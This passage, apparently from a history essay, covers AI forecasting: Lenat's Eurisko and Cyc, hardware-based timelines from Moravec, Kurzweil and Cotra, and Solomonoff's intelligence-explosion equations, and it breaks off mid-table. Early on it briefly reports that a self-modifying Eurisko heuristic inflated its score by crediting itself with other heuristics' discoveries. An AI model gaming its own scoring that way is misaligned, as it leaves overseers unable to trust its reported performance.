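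The victories were partly Lenat's own work. Eurisko spent some 1,300 hours simulating battles, and each morning Lenat threw out heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent. Most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each ship 101, which left 100 after a hit.

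Eurisko was much worse at improving itself. Lenat had written its control procedure in a form that it could modify, but its modifications always caused bugs. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to prevent Eurisko from modifying part of the code to stop such behavior. In 500 hours on mathematics, the program found 11 heuristics that Lenat considered valuable, but no powerful ones specific to the subject.

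Lenat's explanation for these limits changed. In 1983 he mainly blamed the way Eurisko represented its heuristics. Each had been a block of about 60 lines of code, and the program improved after he split them into pieces of about three lines. He even thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped it in Traveller, because it had few preconceptions about fleet design. By 1987 he and Feigenbaum were writing that the real limit was this missing common knowledge, and that they had been wrong to hope it was representation. They described no experiment that compared the two explanations.

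Haase argued for a third explanation, that a process of discovery stops when it can't use its new concepts to build further ones. The heuristic that led AM to numbers fired only once, because it could not work on its own results. Each of these explanations would account for why self-modification did not lead to sustained improvement. But one program on early-1980s computers is weak evidence about self-improvement in general.

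### A million things

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program that knows very little can learn only very slowly. They compared Eurisko to a campfire that burns out because it is too small and too far from the trees. People would therefore have to enter a large stock of common knowledge by hand, after which the program could learn faster by reading and by talking to people. (Two years earlier, Solomonoff had included a machine that could read English as a milestone in his own forecast.) Once the program had learned what humanity knows, it would have to do research to learn more.

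They estimated that the stock would take under a million "frames", or descriptions of concepts, and would cost about $50 million and two centuries of work, divided among enough people to finish in about a decade. Reading might take another decade and would end in "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". They gave three reasons for the figure of a million:

- An encyclopaedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames an article, gives 900,000.
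- Minsky guessed that people store four long-term memories an hour. Over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to the age of 21, that makes 800,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project planned for 200,000 words, with a frame for each word in each of a few languages.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each estimate is the product of two guesses. Lenat and Feigenbaum also knew of two methods that gave much larger numbers: counting the connections in the brain and counting the details in mental images. They set both aside because it was unclear what the results meant.

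The date depended on when reading would overtake entering facts by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew curves for this without putting numbers on them, but a simple version shows how sensitive the forecast was. Let K be the number of things the program knows, let people enter h things a year, and let reading add c·K a year. Reading is the faster method once

K > h/c.

Suppose that people enter 100,000 things a year and that the program learns little by reading before it reaches the threshold. If c is 0.1, the threshold is a million things, which takes people ten years to enter. If c is 0.01, the threshold is ten million, which takes a century. Nobody could measure c in 1987, because no program could read well enough.

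In this version, knowledge grows exponentially past the threshold, as in the growth equation with r = 1, until the program has read everything worth reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that only experience would show whether discoveries came faster or slower beyond the frontier of human knowledge. They were sure of this feedback only for knowledge that people already had.

### What happened to Cyc

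Lenat had already begun the project, Cyc, in 1984. His team went through an encyclopaedia sentence by sentence, entering what the writer had assumed readers knew. Someone writing about using coke to turn ore into metal, for instance, would assume readers knew that coke and ore are each worth less than metal.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported on the first decade, and Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, gives totals for 40 years.

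| | Forecast of 1987 | By 1995 | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Under a million frames | About 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms | 30 million rules |
| Work | About 200 person-years | About 100 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | Not given | $200 million |

The units differ, since one frame can hold many axioms, so it is hard to say whether Cyc was ahead of its plan in 1995 or well behind. Cyc eventually received ten times the planned work and four times the planned money, but learning by reading never replaced entering knowledge by hand. Cyc also holds about three times as many rules as the ten million statements that Good thought a person could learn in a lifetime.

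Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes how its company, Cycorp, sold services to pay for work on the knowledge base. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. But 32 years after the project began, Cycorp was still interviewing experts and entering their knowledge, although the project was intended to make such interviews unnecessary.

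Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so, and complains that Cycorp's secrecy makes its abilities hard to judge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use it. Cyc passed the threshold given in the forecast without learning to read on its own. The actual threshold may be higher than 30 million rules.

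### The enthusiasm of the 1980s

Lenat did the early work on Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium that American companies had formed because they feared Japanese competition. In 1981 Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its engineers wanted machines in which many processors worked at the same time, using logic to draw conclusions from a large knowledge base. Britain also responded, restoring much of the AI funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

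By the time the Japanese project wound down in 1992, it had spent about $400 million and built fast parallel machines for logic. Few businesses wanted them, because ordinary computers had become cheap and fast, and the organisers gave the software away. The engineers had made machines draw conclusions faster, but on Feigenbaum's principle the main limit had always been a lack of knowledge.

Muehlhauser finds that the enthusiasm of these years was mostly about narrow commercial products. A program that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 systems in use. Nearly every large American company had an AI group, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Meanwhile, senior researchers were warning against exaggeration, and they coined the term "AI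 winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom. Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank said that the new products used programming techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical.

Cyc is the best candidate for an exception to Muehlhauser's finding about this period, though one such project does not overturn it. Its founders expected machines to have human-level breadth of knowledge within about two decades, and then to do their own research. Their forecast isn't among the three from 1971 to 1992 in the collection that Muehlhauser examined. One could leave it out because knowing as much as a person is not the same as being able to do everything a person can. Lenat and Feigenbaum would probably not have accepted that distinction, since they held that intelligence consisted almost entirely of knowledge. But they were less confident than their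 reputation suggests. They claimed overwhelming evidence for the Knowledge Principle, a "moderate basis" for their programme, and only "suggestive" evidence that anyone could carry it out before 2000.

### Reading without the seed

Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, get most of their knowledge from text. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in trillions of tokens and adjusts its internal numbers after each error. Nobody enters common sense beforehand, although Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a machine could not learn from text without it. They also mocked the hope that a neural network only had to be "big enough".

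Researchers had used sentences such as "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it" to show how much a program must know to understand English. To work out what "it" means, a reader has to know that people want dogs more often than windows. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues turned such puzzles into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019 a language model could answer about 90 per cent of the questions without a million hand-written frames of knowledge.

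The founders of Cyc were right that broad knowledge makes a machine far more capable and that it would get most of this knowledge from text. They were wrong about the order of the stages and the form the knowledge would take. They also greatly underestimated how much reading a machine would need. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, very roughly 270,000 times as much.

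Nor does the rate of learning take off at a threshold in the way their curves suggested. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to the prediction errors of several hundred models. The part of the error that more text can remove was proportional to

1/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. Halving that part of the error takes about twelve times as much text. A later re-analysis put the exponent nearer 0.37, which reduces the factor to six or seven. Either way, each further improvement costs more reading than the one before. A smooth fall in prediction error can still go with sudden gains on particular tasks, so the formula doesn't rule out thresholds in ability.

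In one of his last papers, Lenat argued that joining a system like Cyc to language models could make the models more trustworthy and predictable, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. MYCIN could list every rule behind its advice, which a language model cannot reliably do. Other researchers still want a shared store of explicit knowledge. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, which came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, has a more modest aim than Cyc's and proposes separate modules that developers could use in practical applications.

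### Sutton's lesson and the supply of text

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by trial and reward), reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Feigenbaum. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he wrote that over 70 years the methods that make best use of computation had won by a large margin. In his account, researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and others eventually overtook them by using search or learning on much faster computers. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Lenat and Feigenbaum had conceded part of this in 1987, writing that raw speed might be enough to beat everyone at chess, but they treated chess as a special case because the target was fixed.

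Language models learn from data with general methods and enormous amounts of computing, which seems to support Sutton again. But the data are what people have written down, so a model trained on encyclopaedias, textbooks and computer code receives far more human knowledge than Cyc ever did. Sutton partly accepted this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

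The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sutton's examples are evidence against researchers designing knowledge into a program by hand, as Cyc's team did, but they don't show that a machine can do without the knowledge. A machine can do without it in Go. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned only from games against itself and beat an earlier champion program 100 games to none. But the rules of Go fit on a page and determine who has won, while medicine and law have no such short set of rules for judging success.

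If models get their knowledge from text, the supply of text matters. In "Will We Run Out of Data?", Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, within a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same pace. Qwen3's training set, at 36 trillion tokens, was twice the size of its predecessor's, and three more doublings would bring it to 288 trillion, close to the estimated stock.

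Developers were already finding ways to extend the supply of training text in 2025. Alibaba extracted text from scanned documents and had earlier models write textbooks, questions and code to train Qwen3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a model reword existing text for Kimi K2. In one of its tests, a model trained ten times on the same passages answered about 24 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, while a model trained once on each of ten rewordings answered about 29 per cent. Rewording helps a model learn the facts in a text, but it cannot add facts that nobody has written down.

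Machines can gain new knowledge without text when they can check their own answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment on competition mathematics in which a program marked a model's final answers right or wrong, with no human solutions to copy. The model's score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, but it had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Lenat had set the same condition for automated discovery in 1983, when he wrote that a program must be able to run or simulate its experiments. Mathematics and programming meet that condition far more easily than medicine does.

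## How did computing power come to set the date?

Feigenbaum and Lenat blamed the disappointments of the early 1970s on programs that knew too little, but Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, blamed the computers, which he thought were about a million times too weak. If he was right, a forecaster could estimate how much computing a brain does, extend the falling price of hardware, and find the year when a machine of that power would become affordable, without guessing when someone would understand intelligence. This became the most common way to predict when machine intelligence would arrive.

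### Moore's law

The best-known hardware trend began as a calculation about manufacturing costs. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), Gordon Moore, research director of the chip-maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that adding components to a chip spreads its fixed costs over more of them but makes a fault more likely. At any time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. Moore estimated that number at about 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He expected home computers to follow, but he did not mention intelligent machines.

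Moore drew his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) reports that he later recalled having "blindly extrapolated" it. The forecast held for the decade. In 1975 he slowed it, and WikiChip quotes him as expecting a doubling every two years "by the end of the decade". Over twenty years, a forecaster who extends the original version of Moore's law, with its yearly doubling, predicts about a thousand times as much growth as one who extends the two-year version.

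Chip-makers adopted Moore's law as a schedule, which is why the museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bloom and his colleagues found that the companies kept to it for decades only by hiring more and more researchers.

### Moravec's million

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, measured the gap between computers and brains in two ways, starting with vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image. A PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match it. Moravec reduced this figure by a factor of about ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the image.

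He then estimated the brain's processing rate from its nerve cells. If the brain has 40 billion and each can switch a thousand times a second, it processes 40 trillion binary digits (bits) a second, about a million times the maximum rate of a PDP-10.

The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as cheap processors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that. In 1976, a computer not much weaker than a PDP-10 cost only $1,000, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. By his forecast, equivalent computing power would cost about $1 million in 1986.

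Moravec compared AI to flight, where even a roof shingle will fly if the engine is strong enough, and where engineers learned most of their aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes. He did not think computing power alone would produce intelligence, but he expected fast computers to let researchers try many clumsy methods and keep the best. The resulting programs would then help improve the systems they ran on, a small version of the feedback claim.

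Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also pointed out that a slow computer with enough memory can run any program a fast one can, if people are willing to wait. By Moravec's own figures of 1,000 operations an image and 160 seconds an operation, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, to process one picture as fully as a person does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should be able to demonstrate how to solve vision by brute force if he really knew how.

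That is a fair test for anyone who claims to have the program already. It is a weaker answer to Moravec's point about experiments, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture can process only about 200 a year and so learns very slowly. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power, but he wanted ideas more. Muehlhauser quotes him as asking in 1977 for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project".

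### From the retina to the brain

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his predicted dates changed. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings that could connect a million processors within ten years for a few billion dollars. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he based the date on when a $10,000 computer would match the brain, which he expected in about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he was basing it on a $1,000 computer.

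Over the same period he raised his estimate of the brain's power from one trillion operations a second to 10 trillion and then 100 trillion. That hundredfold increase adds fewer than seven doublings to the wait, while assuming a $1,000 machine instead of one costing a few billion dollars adds more than twenty. On these figures, he postponed the date mostly because he no longer expected anyone to pay for a large machine, and much less because of what he had learned about the brain.

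Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, derives the last of these estimates from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

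The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second. This method usefully compares a piece of nervous tissue with a program that does the same job, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, which nobody had shown. Moravec checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that fraction either.

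### Two estimates from one company

In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, David Waltz (1988) used a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Waltz was a scientist at Thinking Machines Corporation, whose Connection Machine had up to 65,536 small processors working at once. By the mathematician Jack Schwartz's figures, the brain was twenty million times as powerful as this machine. Five Connection Machines would cost $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the time, and the brain would still be four million times as powerful as all five together.

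A US defence research programme was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power in ten years, or roughly a doubling every year. A four-million-fold increase takes about 22 doublings, and Waltz expected a $20 million machine to match the brain's processing by 2012. Memory was getting ten times cheaper every five years, so enough of it would cost $20 million in 2017.

Waltz thought the software for an intelligent machine would take until well after 2017, and he called the hardware probably the easiest part of the task. Even a machine with the right structure might need twenty years to grow up, as a person does, and he doubted that the first attempt would work.

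Hillis, who had designed the Connection Machine, gave a much lower figure for memory in the same issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Experiments suggested to him that people commit no more than a few bits a second to long-term memory. He concluded that an intelligent machine would need about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. Turing had used the same figure in 1950, and ordinary computers could already store that much. Waltz's figure is about 300 million times as large, a difference that comes to 42 years on Waltz's own price trend.

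Waltz estimated the physical capacity of the brain, while Hillis estimated how much space the knowledge a person acquires would take up if stored as compactly as possible. Nobody knew which amount a machine would need.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil told Computerworld in an interview that ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations a second would be enough to emulate all the regions of the brain. On his timeline, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2020. He expects human-level AI later, with an AI matching people at every task by 2029, a forecast he has made many times, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

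Kurzweil allowed the years in between for developing the software. He said that brain-scan data were doubling every year, and he expected the scans to yield a detailed simulation of every brain region by the late 2020s. The date of 2029 therefore depends on a forecast about neuroscience as well as on the price of chips. In a talk for the website Edge, he acknowledged that many people who accepted his hardware forecast were less sure about the software.

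For 2045, his date for the singularity, AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs an argument that depends largely on hardware. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations a second each make 10²⁶ for the whole of humanity. In the early 2030s, Kurzweil reckoned, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then equal all living brains:

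10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶.

Kurzweil projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all living human brains. He treated that multiple as the threshold for the Singularity. AI Impacts gives no calculation by Kurzweil to show why the threshold should be a billion, and describes it as a guess.

The trend is also unusually steep. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 14 years takes 30 doublings, or one every five or six months. Kurzweil expected this because, under his law of accelerating returns, the doubling time shrinks. At a steady 18 months per doubling, the same growth would take 45 years and end in the late 2070s.

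Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed about how steadily computing power had grown. Kurzweil wrote in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* that computers had doubled in power for the same cost every 18 months since the beginning of the twentieth century. Moravec found a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, which imply a doubling every four years in the first period and every two years in the second.

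| Forecast | Power of the brain, per second | Hardware trend | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 4 × 10¹³ bits | 1,000 times cheaper in ten years | $1 million | About 1986 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations | Past fall in computing costs | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| Waltz, 1988 | 7 × 10¹⁹ bits | 1,000 times faster in ten years | $20 million | 2012, or 2017 with memory |
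| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions | Doubling every year by the late 1990s | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ calculations | Doubling time keeps shrinking | $1,000 | 2020 for hardware, 2029 for human-level AI |

### What a thousandfold error does

All the hardware dates in the table come from the same kind of calculation. Let B be the computing power of the brain, M the power that the chosen sum of money buys today, and d the doubling time. If d stays constant, the wait is

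d × log₂(B/M).

If the estimate of B is too low by a factor of a thousand, the trend must continue for ten more doublings. The date then moves 15 years later if the doubling time is 18 months, and 20 years later if it is two years.

In a more extreme example, Grace (2015) took three estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ calculations a second, and assumed that the price of computing falls tenfold every four years. On the lowest estimate, in 2027 a simulated brain would be able to compete on price with a person paid $100 an hour. On the highest estimate, which is ten million times larger, this would happen only 28 years later, in 2055.

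The method looks robust because even if the brain is a thousand times more complicated than Moravec thought, the predicted date only moves later. Someone who raises this objection has also accepted the forecast's other assumptions. The doubling time matters more, because the wait is directly proportional to it. Waltz's 22 doublings take 22 years at one a year but 44 years at one every two years.

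The formula also has no term for software, so it gives the same year whether or not researchers know how to write the program. It predicts only when a machine of a certain power will be available. By that measure, Moravec did well. He had forecast 100 trillion instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, does about 80 trillion standard calculations a second, and more at the lower precision that AI programs use. Kurzweil was too optimistic. Two years after his date, the card provided only about a two-hundredth of the 10¹⁶ calculations a second he had forecast for $1,000. The card is not a generally intelligent machine, and neither result shows when one will exist.

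### Cotra's biological anchors

Brain-equivalence forecasts mostly estimated the power needed to run an intelligent program. A neural network also has to learn, and for a large model this takes far more computation than answering a question. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around that cost. She asked when someone would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model has four parts:

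1. Estimate how many calculations the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that number every year, because better algorithms get the same result with less computation.
3. Extend the fall in the price of computation.
4. Estimate how much money a developer would be willing to spend on one training run.

The date comes when

spending × calculations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

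reaches the requirement of 2020. Researchers call the left-hand side effective computation.

Cotra estimated the requirement from several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the model's name. The smallest estimate is the computation a brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ calculations, or 10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds (32 years). The largest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. The estimates in between are for training neural networks about as powerful as a brain, and they depend on how long the network must work before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. If that takes a day instead of a second, each example takes 86,400 times as much computation.

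Cotra did not know which anchor was right, so she gave each a weight and combined the results into a probability for every year. She gave the smallest anchor little weight, and there is now evidence against it. Training GPT-4, which was released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by a common estimate, twenty times the brain's 10²⁴, but GPT-4 was not generally intelligent.

The model's median date was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that a system able to automate AI research would be enough.

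In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed the model, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. The report card compared Cotra's inputs, and those of a later version by Tom Davidson, with data and projections from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, so they largely foresaw the boom in data centres. They had left out the growing length of training runs. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the rate in the data was about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate cuts the computation needed by a factor of 14 and the second by a factor of 59,000.

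Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, and by 2019 it was 44 times smaller. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise directly for something nobody had built. But progress on a fixed, fairly easy target turned out to be a poor guide to progress at the frontier, where researchers had more left to discover.

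On Astral Codex Ten's figures, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The model has to cross a gap of roughly twelve factors of ten between the systems of 2020 and the requirement. At constant rates, that takes

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years or 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Cotra's median was later than the first figure implies, partly because she expected spending to level off. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

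Alexander concludes that Cotra's premises were impressively right but her date was about twenty years too late. He can check the premises against data, but nobody has yet built general machine intelligence, so he is judging her date against the forecasts of 2026, which could also be wrong.

The episode shows how much a detailed model can depend on one number. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's forecast was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added almost in passing that her figure for algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers. The second point has so far mattered more than the first. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, objected that she had treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers. Using a range for each would have made early dates more likely in her model, which gave a probability of less than 10 per cent to dates as early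 as the typical forecast of 2026.

### Do methods follow machines?

McCarthy's objection applies to Cotra's model too, since more computation helps only if researchers have methods that can use it. Yudkowsky argued that future methods might differ so much from current ones that nobody could express the change as a percentage. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but many people could by 1920. Alexander answered that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that "effective computation" still described progress fairly well.

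Moravec replied more generally that methods depend on machines. In *ripples and puddles*, he called it "preposterous" to think that existing hardware was sufficient for sensing, because the eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data a second. His best evidence was that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, because the falling price of computing gave them cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When their computers got faster in the 1990s, robots soon drove long distances at speed, and programs for reading printed text moved from hand-built rules for the shapes of letters to learning from examples.

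This is suggestive, but hardware and methods were improving together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on this point in an exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Hanson observed that if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later gave Moravec's side a stronger case. By 1986 researchers had published the main training method, backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. For many years it gave mixed results on large problems. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two graphics cards in less than a week and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations.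 A machine doing a million calculations per second, like those Moravec complained about, would have needed more than 15,000 years, so no researcher in 1976 could have found out by experiment that the method worked.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 depended on how much computation was used. An earlier estimate had put that gain at a factor of 22,000, but the paper's small experiments and the published literature could account for less than a factor of 100. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation and would have looked much smaller on a small computer.

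Researchers still had to invent the methods that worked. McCarthy was also right that the ideas of his own day were not enough. By 2008 the largest supercomputers were about a billion times as fast as a PDP-10, but nobody has made the search and logic programs of 1976 generally intelligent by running them on such machines. Cheap computation seems to have been necessary for the methods that worked, and it helped researchers recognise them, but it did not determine when they would be invented.

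### How fast computation is growing

For most of this history, forecasters assumed a fixed price for the machine and expected computing power to grow as hardware improved. Since about 2010, developers have also spent much more on computing. Estimates by Epoch AI and its collaborators separate the sources of growth.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading models | 4 to 5 times | As given | 2010 to 2024 |
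| Cost of training leading models | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 3.1 | 2016 to 2024 |
| Graphics-card calculations per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.3 to 1.4 | 2006 to 2021 |
| Efficiency of language-model algorithms | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | 2012 to 2023 |

The last row comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The range is wide because they had to infer the rate from models that differed in many ways. Astral Codex Ten's more recent figures, which include projections of companies' plans, are annual growth factors of 3.6 for computation and 3.0 for algorithms.

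Falling hardware prices, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extended, now explain only a small part of the growth in training computation. Rising spending explains more, but it cannot keep growing at 2.4 times a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $630 billion in ten years. If spending levelled off while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates in the table, effective computation would grow a little under fourfold a year, close to the rate that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Growth might be slower even than that, because researchers need large computers to find and test better algorithms.

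## When did the explosion become an equation with a date?

Good had guessed when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive, but he did not calculate how fast the explosion would proceed. Most hardware forecasts gave only the date when a computer would match the brain. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff calculated both a date and a pace. He used the falling price of computing to estimate when machines could do as much research as people, then assumed those machines would make computing even cheaper. In his equations, the size of the research community becomes infinite within a few years. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls this "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the technological singularity.

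Solomonoff had a degree in physics and had attended the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) recounts that by about age 16 he was looking for a general technique for solving all problems. As a student he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but nobody responded.

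### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the future of AI into stages, starting from one that had already passed.

| Milestone | What it is | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
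| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in several fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | From the equations |

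Solomonoff called B the most critical bottleneck. He thought too few people were working on general theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems had drawn bright graduate students away from it. He also knew that researchers had made little progress towards C. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Lenat had not got Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself.

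If "a few years" means three, the likelier range for B implies a machine of human ability between 1995 and 2023. Solomonoff offered that range as a personal feeling, without a calculation. The order of the stages was also uncertain, since language models learned to use almost any English text before anyone had a general theory of problem solving.

### The two equations

Solomonoff let c be the size of the computer science community, including any artificial members, and x the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at time zero. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, on a scale where R = 1 buys, at the prices of time zero, enough machines in a year to match the whole human community. His equations are

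dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

In the equation for c, the community grows by whatever the money buys. The left side of the equation for x is the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar, so a community twice as large improves computers at twice the rate. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles x every four years, which makes A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733 and the doubling time 4/c years.

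To solve the equations, rewrite the one for x as dx/dt = A·c·x and divide it by the one for c. The x cancels, leaving

dx/dc = A·c/R.

Since x = 1 when c = 1, this gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R),

and putting that back into dc/dt = R·x gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

At time zero the term with c² − 1 is zero, so the community grows only because someone is spending money on it. Any positive R pushes c above 1, and as c rises, the squared term dominates. The equation then behaves like dA/dt = k·A^r with r = 2, whose solution is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

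Solomonoff published waiting times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and Sandberg repeats them. Integrating the equation directly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so the errors are too small to matter. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long.

### From dollars to a date

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so a community of ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved about every four years, it would fall a thousandfold in forty years, and the community would cost $100 million in 2025, which he took as time zero. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of the community each year, so R = 0.1 and the infinity would come about 11 years later, in 2036.

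Working through the equations with R = 0.1 shows how late most of the growth comes.

| Size of the community | Time left before infinity | Computing power per dollar | Its doubling time |
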